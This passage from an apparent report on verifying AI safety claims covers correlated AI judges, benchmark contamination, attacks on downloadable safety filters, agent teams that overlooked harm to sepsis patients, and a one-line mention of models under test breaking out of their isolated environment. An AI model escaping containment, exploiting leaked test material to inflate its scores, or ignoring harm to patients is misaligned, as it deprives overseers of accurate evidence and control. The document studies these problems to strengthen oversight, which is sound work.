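Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers in cases where the right choice was already known. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two kinds of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They converted this into an effective number of independent judges:

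*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between them. The same correction applied earlier to ten phrasings of one harmful request. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than five. This measures how much averaging reduces random variation in the result, not how often the majority is right.

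Ignoring the correlation can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges compare two sets of answers on samples of 100 pairs from one category. They found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as separate observations, but in 52% when they counted each pair once. A developer who wanted to show that a new safeguard beat the old one could get a more impressive result just by adding judges and counting every vote separately.

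The most accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel with weaker judges can be more independent and still give worse answers. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best judges alone.

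*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had already found the same tendency across many more models, 71 in all. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the one third expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

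Checkers' errors can be highly correlated even if the checkers don't share a blind spot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies on 568 questions. But two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have a correlation of 1, since both would be wrong by the same amount in the same direction each time. Problems with the human answer key can also make errors correlate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, and lists unstated grading conventions, disagreement among the human graders and similarities between the models as possible causes. A person who reads some of the disputed cases can often tell which cause is responsible, and adding another AI judge is unlikely to work as well.

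### When everyone expects someone else to check

So far the ten checkers have all done their work. If checking takes effort and the benefit goes to everyone, they may all leave it to the others. Diekmann (1985) analysed this as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of *n* people can act at a cost *c*. Everybody receives a benefit *b*, larger than *c*, if at least one person acts, and nothing otherwise.

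Let *q* be the probability that any one person does not act. Someone who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who doesn't act gets *b* unless nobody else acts either, so they get *b*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)) on average. In an equilibrium where everyone acts with the same probability, between 0 and 1, these two amounts must be equal, or everyone would switch to the better choice. So *q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, and *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)), as given in Diekmann (1993). The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

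| Cost as a share of the benefit | Nobody acts, 2 people | Nobody acts, 10 people | Nobody acts, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 7.7% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 1% |

If acting costs a tenth of the benefit, each of two people acts 90% of the time, but each of ten acts only 23% of the time, so the group of ten is nearly eight times as likely as the pair to do nothing. Cutting the cost to a tenth of its original level makes the group of ten about 13 times less likely to do nothing. In this model, making checks cheaper helps a lot, while merely adding people who could check is slightly harmful.

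The prediction about group size is the weaker part. In experiments, each person is less likely to act in a larger group, but larger groups have not generally been more likely to fail. The predicted effect can also reverse if volunteers share the cost, as they might when one publishes a model's replies and others regrade them. If the cost exceeds the benefit to each person, nobody acts. A stranger who would pay $10 to know whether a developer's stated refusal rate is true won't spend $24 to find out, even if a million others would pay the same.

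In Park and Park's game, by contrast, hackers competed for a reward for finding the flaw first, and more hackers made an open system safer. A bounty can turn the volunteer's dilemma into that kind of race.

### Heartbleed and XZ

OpenSSL is free software that much of the internet uses to encrypt traffic. A version released in March 2012 contained a bug, later called Heartbleed, in a feature that let one computer check that another was still connected. The first computer sent a short message and stated its length, and the second sent the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive other data from the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or secret keys.

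Anyone could have read the faulty OpenSSL code, and companies worth billions of dollars relied on it. Yet it remained in use for two years before a Google researcher and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw in 2014. At the time, the OpenSSL project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Large technology companies then pledged several million dollars to it and similar projects. They could have afforded to do so earlier, but each would also have benefited if another company had paid.

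The XZ backdoor was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping to maintain XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools run largely by one volunteer, and gained the authority to publish new versions. In early 2024, two of these versions contained hidden code that could let an attacker take control of some Linux machines through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor that March while investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. It had not yet reached most stable Linux releases.

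Reading the public source code would probably not have revealed the backdoor. Jia Tan hid the harmful program inside files that looked like test data, and included a crucial part of the script that activated it only in the packaged release. Comparing that package with the public code would have turned up the extra script, but such packages routinely contain extra files, so the difference alone wouldn't have looked suspicious. Freund's discovery is good evidence that an outsider can catch what everyone else has missed, but he wasn't looking for a backdoor, so it gives little reason to rely on outsiders to find them.

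### Paying people to find nothing

Blockchains have a related problem, which Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and colleagues named the verifier's dilemma in 2015. On a blockchain, computers called miners competed to add blocks of transactions to a shared record, and the winner earned a reward. Miners were also supposed to check one another's blocks, but nobody paid them for that, and a miner who skipped the check could start on the next block sooner.

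This caused losses on the Bitcoin network in July 2015. A small miner produced a block that broke a newly enforced rule, and miners with roughly half of the network's computing power had been building on blocks without fully checking them. They added several blocks to the invalid chain before the rest of the network overtook it, and large miners lost more than $50,000 in rewards.

Paying for each error found doesn't entirely solve this. If checkers are good, few people will submit false results, so the checkers find few errors and earn little. They then stop checking, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. Suppose one safety claim in 1,000 is false and a check costs $24. The reward for exposing a false claim must exceed $24,000 before checking pays. If an organiser also plants known errors in one claim in 20, a reward of $480 for each error found is enough. The proposal for TrueBit, a system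 for checking computations on a blockchain, includes deliberate errors for this reason. Planted errors have to look like real ones, or checkers will learn to find only the planted ones.

### Nine agents and a missing safety lead

Diekmann's game also has equilibria in which one particular person always acts and the rest rely on them. The group then never fails, but its members need some way to agree on who will act. A November 2026 experiment suggests that teams of AI agents also need a way to agree on this.

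In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but meeting both targets was impossible on the data provided. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

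With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two other models. The single agent and the team used the same underlying model, so a blind spot in the model can't explain the gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did notice. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the job. Across all five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage over teams. The advantage fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix. This suggests that these behaviours explain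 most of the gap, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random. They also used another Claude model to label the behaviours and told it each run's final result first, which could have influenced the labels.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any agent's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. A similar remedy worked best in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The gaps in that task were smaller (3 to 17 points), and diffused responsibility explained them less well.

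These agents were all Claude models working together on one project, not outsiders testing a finished product. Still, the failure of mutual review is relevant to any plan that lets many people check a claim but requires no one to do so. A university or a group of outside researchers could assign each major claim to a named checker, as the manager agent did, while leaving everyone else free to check it.

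### One honest party and a weak referee

For some computations, a client with little computing power can give the same job to several servers and always find the correct answer if at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be right. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how to do this with a technique known as refereed delegation.

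If all the servers return the same answer, the client accepts it. Suppose two of them disagree about the result of a billion-step computation. They started from the same point, so there must be a first step at which they diverged. A referee, who can be the client, asks each server for a hash of its machine's complete state halfway through. If the hashes match, the servers diverged in the second half, and if not, they diverged in the first. The referee repeats this with the half where they diverged, and after about 30 rounds only one step is left, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. The referee carries out that step and sees which server was wrong.

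*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted this to machine learning. Training updates a model's weights over many steps, and hashing billions of weights after every step would be slow, so the parties save their state only occasionally. In a dispute, they rerun the stretch where their records first differ, saving more often, to find the disputed step. They then compare the individual operations inside that step, such as one multiplication of two matrices. The referee needs to perform only one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

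With 20 saved states at each stage, a party to a dispute has to repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100, it repeats about 1% but has to store several terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

All this requires exactly repeatable computation. If two honest parties use different chips and round a sum differently, the referee will trace the dispute to that sum and declare one of them a cheat. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote software that performs additions in the same order on every chip. The 8-billion-parameter model took about twice as long as normal to run this way. At least two parties have to do the full computation, but the total was still far less work than the cryptographic proofs available then, which took at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. FlashProve has since narrowed that difference a great deal. The repeatable software worked only on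 a single graphics chip, whereas developers spread the largest models over many.

Refereed delegation could settle a dispute about whether a particular open-weight model gave a particular reply. Like any rerun, it requires the weights, so the developer of a closed model would have to share them with at least two appointed parties. Refereed delegation can't settle whether the reply counts as a refusal. It also can't help when every party makes the same mistake, because the referee steps in only when somebody disagrees. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the parties must be unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, and that someone has to pay them for doing the work and for taking part in disputes.

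### A public log with interested readers

In Certificate Transparency, outsiders check website certificates at enormous scale. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate to prove its identity. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site's address. Browsers trust many of these authorities, and any one of them can sign a false certificate for any site. In 2011 attackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates.

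Under Certificate Transparency, several organisations run public logs where certificate authorities record the certificates they issue. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have received it. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the website's owner can find it by searching the logs.

In September 2015, Google found that an authority owned by the security company Symantec had issued a preliminary certificate for google.com without Google's permission during an internal test (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015), Symantec then investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google found several more questionable ones using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work", and Symantec looked again and found another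 164. Outsiders with a public log had shown that Symantec's first account was badly incomplete, even though Symantec had full access to its own records.

Google could check easily and had a strong reason to do so, because a false certificate for google.com threatens Google more than anyone else. No one is similarly placed to check a developer's claim about its refusal rate, because the people whom a dangerous reply might harm don't know that they are the ones at risk.

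Even a party that is obviously responsible for checking can fail to do so. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. The certificates appeared in the public logs, and Cloudflare operates such logs and sells alerts based on them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) admits that its system did not send alerts for numerical addresses. It also says the company had not switched on alerts for all its own sites because there were too many to review by hand.

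Outsiders noticed the certificates before Cloudflare did. The company mishandled two private reports in early September 2025 before it responded to a public one, *Incident Report*, which Zhang (2025) posted to a mailing list about web security. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It called the discovery lucky because Fina had entered them in a public log, even though most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't require this.

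## How much can be published before tests and safeguards lose their value

Outsiders can search certificate logs because a website certificate works just as well when everyone can read it, but an AI test may work less well once it is public. If a developer publishes the 500 requests behind its 94% refusal rate, later models may learn the right responses to those requests without becoming any safer. If it publishes how a filter works, attackers can study it. Some test materials, such as detailed questions and answers about biological weapons, are dangerous in themselves. A developer can write a new test and can often repair an exposed filter, but nobody can take back published instructions for making a weapon.

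### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when test items, or material very close to them, get into a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of text from the web, where tests are published.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing problems from public software projects, is a prominent example of a published test that lost its value. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped to create. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check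 whether it had. The results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. The researchers tested four base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one new question, let it keep writing after it had answered, and checked whether the extra text contained other questions and answers from the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. It also reproduced a typing error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

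When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The drop probably overstates what ERNIE gained from the leaked items, since it could have solved some of them anyway. But the method misses items that a model has learned from and can't reproduce word for word.

Agents show signs of the same problem. In an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, 23% of attempts by Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model, stated rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden grading tests, while none of its predecessor's attempts did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found such rules on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for the predecessor. One example is weak evidence because the model could have learned the rule, the permitted range of each voice in a choral exercise, from any harmony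 textbook. It is harder to explain why K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that contamination had raised the scores of most of 47 public models by similar amounts, so it rarely changed their order. ERNIE appears to be one of the exceptions. The researchers had calibrated their method on 74 models, most of which they had deliberately contaminated by a known amount. The finding is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but a safety claim is usually about the score itself. If a model has learned to refuse 70% of the requests on a published test and refuses 80% of unfamiliar ones, it will score 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 94%, rather than 80%.

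Safety filters may have this problem too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points.

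The comparison is not entirely fair, because more than a third of the public prompts were harmless and hardly any of the new ones were. Even assuming Qwen3Guard classified every harmless prompt correctly, it caught about 85% of the public attacks and 29% of the new ones. Contamination may explain much of that gap, but the new attacks also differed in style and may have been harder.

### When attackers can read the safeguard

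Anyone can download the filters in Young's study. An attacker can therefore test thousands of prompts privately, then send only the ones that work to a product that uses the filter. Young found a type of prompt that made two of the filters write harmful content instead of blocking it. The study also cites recent research in which attacks adapted to particular models succeeded nearly every time. But defenders can also download the filters and find flaws like the one Young discovered.

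In 2002 the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson proved in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that, under standard assumptions about how people find bugs, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

Suppose bug *i* makes a random test fail with probability *r*ᵢ. After *t* tests, the chance that nobody has found this bug is about *e*^(−*r*ᵢ*t*), so the chance that the next test fails is about Σ *r*ᵢ*e*^(−*r*ᵢ*t*). Testers usually find the common bugs first. In a large program, the sum is roughly *K*/*t* over a wide range of *t*, so doubling the amount of testing roughly halves the failure rate. The constant *K* depends on how good the code was at the start.

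Let *K* be 1, and suppose the defenders test an open system for 10,000 hours. An attacker then needs about 10,000 hours to find a bug they missed. Now suppose that closing the system makes every bug five times as hard to find. In 10,000 hours, the defenders find only as many bugs as they would have found in 2,000 hours on the open system, so an attacker with the code could find a remaining bug in about 2,000 hours. Without the code, the attacker needs five times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

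Secrecy does help if the defenders can see the code and the attacker can't. The attacker would then need 50,000 hours. Anderson replied that a commercial product soon has tens of thousands of outside users, who together test it far more than the company's staff did before release. This reply is less convincing for AI safeguards, because few ordinary users send harmful requests. If the developer's staff do most of the serious testing, with full access, keeping the details from attackers may give it a lasting advantage.

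Park and Park's game gave a result more favourable to openness because secrecy drove away well-meaning researchers but not criminals. Anderson's argument assumes that the amount of testing stays the same, that there are many bugs, that they are independent and statistically alike, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson didn't expect real systems to meet all these assumptions, and thought the useful question was which side gains when one fails.

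Slow repairs favour the attacker. IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems only after customers had reported them eight times, on average. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* describes a company that had nine months' notice before a flaw was published and spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. A developer can update a filter on its own servers quickly, but may have to retrain a model to change what it refuses.

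The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version but can't make everyone install it, and people who want the old version will keep it. In Anderson's formula, testing normally keeps lowering the failure rate after release. For a copy that someone has already downloaded, the rate stays where it was on release day, while attackers can keep searching for flaws as long as they like.

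Defenders may also never look for bugs. As Anderson points out, how far people can trust a component depends on how much scrutiny it gets, and volunteers tend to fix what annoys them. Even hard-working defenders are at a disadvantage when there are many rare bugs. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker who can use any of them needs about 1,000 hours to find one. Defenders who spend a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but have only a 0.1% chance of finding the one the attacker found. A language model that accepts any text as input may well have this many rare bugs, whether or not the developer publishes its safeguards.

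The assumption that bugs are independent can fail badly. For about 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors that few people outside the industry had examined. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had delayed attacks for a long time, but it had also kept out people who could have shown the banks how weak the design was.

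Developers can apply this argument to each part of a safety mechanism. While a published scoring script or measured error rate for a filter gives an attacker little help, the filter itself gives much more, so publishing it makes sense mainly when capable defenders will examine it and the developer can replace it quickly.

### Tests that are dangerous to read

A good test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may need questions and correct answers about the hardest steps. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) count as hazardous any detailed advice on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on carrying out critical parts of an attack, or on specific pathogens where the facts are not widely known. They argue for withholding this information because the harm could be severe, not because a published test is known to have helped an attacker.

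Test methods can be sensitive, as well as test questions. In *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn that techniques for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model may be unsafe to share. But an outsider who doesn't know the technique can't tell whether a low score means the model lacks an ability or the testers failed to bring it out.

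Secrecy of this kind can leave readers with little idea of what a test measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or for planning, or how technical the answers had to be. Anthropic could have described both without publishing anything dangerous.

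### The most important claims are often the hardest to check

In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues named this pattern the "evidential inversion" in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They argue that in most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure when a claim matters more, but that the reverse is often true for safety claims about the most capable models. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, but a company may publish its conclusion that its model poses little risk to society without a method that readers could follow.

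Their table of missing materials, shortened here, covers five types of claim. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, and a reward model scores replies during training.

| Example claim | What a checker needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a benchmark | Prompts, judging method, scoring rules, model version | Prompts, instructions to graders, reason for the pass mark |
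| Training cut toxic replies by 80% | Training settings, reward model, original model, test software | Reward model and test software |
| Outside testers found no help with weapons above a threshold | Test procedure, threshold and the reason for it, scope | Procedure and reason for the threshold |
| The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, the principles used in training, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
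| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, scoring criteria, graders' qualifications | A precise method and independent access |

The table is a good checklist but weaker evidence of how common each gap is. Vishwarupe and colleagues drew on an index in which major developers averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency, but they chose the five types of claim and judged the gaps themselves. The pattern also has a partly innocent explanation, because weapons can do more harm than image recognition, so claims about them matter more and the test materials are more dangerous.

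One proposal is for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require authors to list each safety claim in a paper and assign it to one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Everything needed to rerun the test | Full ordinary empirical support |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | The materials to a panel or approved auditors; a summary and reasons for redactions to the public | Strong but qualified support |
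| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context only, not a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release |

The restricted tier is the most useful part of the proposal because it discourages secrecy. Authors may keep everything to themselves, but if they do, they can't use the result to argue that a model is safe to release.

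An invented example in the paper shows how the controlled tier would work. A panel examines 2,400 secret prompts about weapons and agrees that a model stayed below a danger threshold. It also reports that the AI judge disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample, and that nobody had tested the model as an agent or checked whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test. At that rate, human graders would have overturned about 190 of the 2,400 verdicts, which could matter a lot if the result was close to the threshold. The public never sees the prompts but learns enough from the panel to judge how far to trust the result.

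Readers would still have to trust the panel. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that few reviewers are qualified and some have ties to the companies. They propose fixed terms, logs of who opened which files, and a rule that reviewers step aside if they have worked with the authors in the past five years. The trial would cover at most five papers a cycle, at 40 to 60 hours each. A conference can enforce these rules only on papers submitted to it, and developers publish many of their most important safety claims in their own reports. Readers could apply the same tiers to those reports without waiting for NeurIPS.

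### A test that stays secret until after the run

If the materials are safe enough to publish eventually, testers can keep them secret for a while and still let everyone check them later. Suppose a university group wants to test the 94% claim with 1,000 new requests.

1. The group puts the requests, the grading rule and a long random string in one file and publishes a commitment to it, the short fingerprint described earlier. Without the random string, someone who guessed the contents could confirm the guess by computing the fingerprint.
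2. The developer states which version of the model it is offering. The group sends the requests and saves the replies.
3. The group reports that the model refused 870 requests, or 87%, with a margin of about ±2.1 points. It also publishes a fingerprint of the replies.
4. Six months later, the group publishes both files. Anyone can recompute the fingerprints, read the requests and grade the replies again.

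The developer's figure came from 500 requests and has a similar margin of error, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points, and this gap is 7. The model may have learned the published requests, or the new ones may be harder. To find out which, the group could test an older model whose training ended before the developer published its requests. If that model does equally well on both sets, the new requests are probably not harder.

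*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a similar approach to test twenty models. The dataset's creator had kept the questions, answers and source reports off the public web until publication, and the researchers checked for contamination by comparing models with different training cut-off dates.

The fingerprint proves that the university group didn't change the requests after seeing the results, but not that the group wrote only one test. A group that wanted to embarrass the developer could commit to ten tests and later open only the one with the worst score. A public register could prevent this if groups had to open every file they committed to. Readers must also trust that nobody gave the developer the requests in advance, and they can't judge whether the requests are any good until the six months are up.

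A commitment doesn't keep the test secret from the developer during the run. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives all 1,000 requests and could use them to train its next model. To be safe, the group needs new requests for each test. Writing 1,000 requests costs about $8,300, assuming five minutes each at $100 an hour, compared with about $48 to run them at the prices given earlier.

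Releasing only some of the requests may not protect the rest. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines how training a model on reworded copies of some benchmark items can improve its scores on other items it was not trained on. A group that published half of its requests each year could therefore help developers prepare for the other half.

### Tests that stay private

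Some testers never release their questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, has a public leaderboard but a private test set, and publishes only sample items that are not part of the test. Readers have to trust that whoever runs it chose sensible questions and graded them correctly. Outsiders could not have found the image-size shortcut in MSSBench if its images and labels had been private.

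Even a perfectly kept secret doesn't make a test clean. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five ways in which a model can get an answer without having the ability that the test is meant to measure:

- It may have seen the test item, perhaps reworded.
- It may have read the document on which the item was based.
- It may have learned how an event turned out when the test asks it to predict the event.
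- It may have practised so many similar items that it recognises the pattern.
- It may find the answer while the test is running.

Keeping the test private prevents only the first of these. For example, a private medical test based on published case reports may measure whether a model remembers the reports rather than its medical ability.

Agents that can search the web are especially likely to find answers during a test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the search brings up the test question together with its answer. The main defence is cutting off the internet, but it can fail. In July 2026, models under test broke out of the environment meant to isolate them. A test's developers therefore can't guarantee that someone else's run was clean. Angulo and colleagues argue that evaluators should report whether each run was clean and read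 the transcripts for signs that the model found the answer instead of working it out.

Regularly replacing the test is an alternative to long-term secrecy. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well models predict newly published text, and anyone can collect more of it. It warns that a recent publication date doesn't prove the text is new to a model, since new articles can repeat old material. This approach suits refusal tests poorly, because new harmful requests aren't published regularly like news, so someone has to write and grade them.

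### Reporting on tests that nobody else can see

McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a reporting standard for tests on the most dangerous subjects. Its 28 criteria cover what a test is meant to measure, how its designers wrote and graded it, how they got the best performance from the model, how well the model and people did on the same questions, and what the developer concluded. A developer can leave out hazardous details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms the missing information in the report.

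STREAM also asks for at least one sample question and answer, with dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. This gives away little. If Anthropic had published one of its 33 bioweapons questions and a later model had memorised the answer, the score could have risen by at most 3 percentage points.

Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they summarise, 16 were met, fully or in part, by at least one report. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving sample questions, describing in full how the testers got the model to perform at its best, and saying what evidence would prove the developer's conclusions wrong. All three reports came out before STREAM, so they don't show whether developers have since followed it.

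Much of the missing information was harmless. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which one answer to each question was correct. This hid an improvement that showed up on the harder version the test's creators recommend, where a model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

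A report can satisfy every STREAM criterion and still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, and that readers should not use it directly to decide whether a model is safe. If a developer withholds details, readers also have to trust that the independent party saw the real materials and knew enough to spot a problem.

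### Testing with secrets on both sides

When a university group tests a closed model, the developer can see every request the group sends. The Singapore Consensus calls for "double-blindness", in which the evaluator can't directly access the model's weights and the developer can't find out exactly which tests the evaluator ran. For example, the two could send the weights and the tests to a machine that neither controls, which would run the tests and release only the results. The group could then reuse its requests without worrying that the developer had trained on them.

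FlashProve doesn't offer this, because the provider has to run the model on the request and so can read it. Secure chips could hide both, if everyone trusts the manufacturer and nobody has extracted the keys. A neutral organisation could host the test, but both sides would then have to trust its staff and security. The Singapore Consensus says that suitable methods are known to be possible, but researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of evaluation needs and build systems that are efficient enough to use.

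Double-blindness can make disputes over results harder to resolve. If the machine gives a score of 87% and the developer believes that the grader mistook polite refusals for harmful answers, the developer needs to see the replies to prove it. The two sides could agree beforehand to reveal a small random sample if there is a dispute, then retire those requests. By checking 50 of the 1,000 requests, they would probably notice a grader that was wrong a tenth of the time, and the group could still use the other 950.

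## Whether easily checked safeguards are weaker

A developer who wants outsiders to check a safeguard may have to build a simpler one or reveal more about how it works, and either can weaken it. The argument's fourth premise is that the benefit of checking outweighs this loss of strength. Whether that is true depends on how often the stronger safeguard has an undiscovered flaw, and on whether elaborate safeguards are in fact stronger.

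### When the weaker mechanism does better

A flawed safeguard usually still stops some harm, though the formula in the first section treated it as worthless. Suppose mechanism A stops 95% of harm when it works as described, and mechanism B stops 85%. Each starts with a 30% chance of a hidden flaw that would reduce the share of harm it stops to 20%. Outsiders can examine only B, and their reports let the developer remove four fifths of its flaws, which lowers the chance of a remaining flaw to 6%.

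On average, A stops 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 20%, or 72.5% of harm. B stops 0.94 × 85% + 0.06 × 20%, or about 81%. B is the better choice despite its weaker design, because a flaw reduces the share of harm stopped by far more than the ten points that separate the two designs.

If flaws are rare, the order reverses. If *p* is the chance of a flaw before any checking, A's average is 95 − 75*p* and B's is 85 − 13*p*, so A's is higher when *p* is below about 16%.

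| Chance of a hidden flaw before checking | Harm A stops | Harm B stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 84% |
| 16% | 83% | 83% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 81% |

Which safeguard stops more harm also depends on who does the checking. With a 30% chance of a flaw, B stops more than A if outsiders get more than about 36% of B's flaws removed. But if a few experts with deep access got 40% of A's flaws removed, A would stop 81.5% of harm, and B would no longer stop more than A. B would also stop less harm than A if attackers learned enough from the published details that a working B stopped only 75% of harm.

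For someone who mainly fears a collapse, the average can be misleading. With a 5% chance of a flaw, A is better on average but five times as likely as B to stop only a fifth of the harm.

Nobody knows these numbers for real AI safeguards. The model also assumes that the mechanism that is harder to check is ten points stronger. Researchers have tested that kind of assumption on tools that read an AI model's internal activity.

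### A simple tool against an elaborate one

As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The finished probe is only a list of weights, and anyone with the activations and the examples can quickly refit it.

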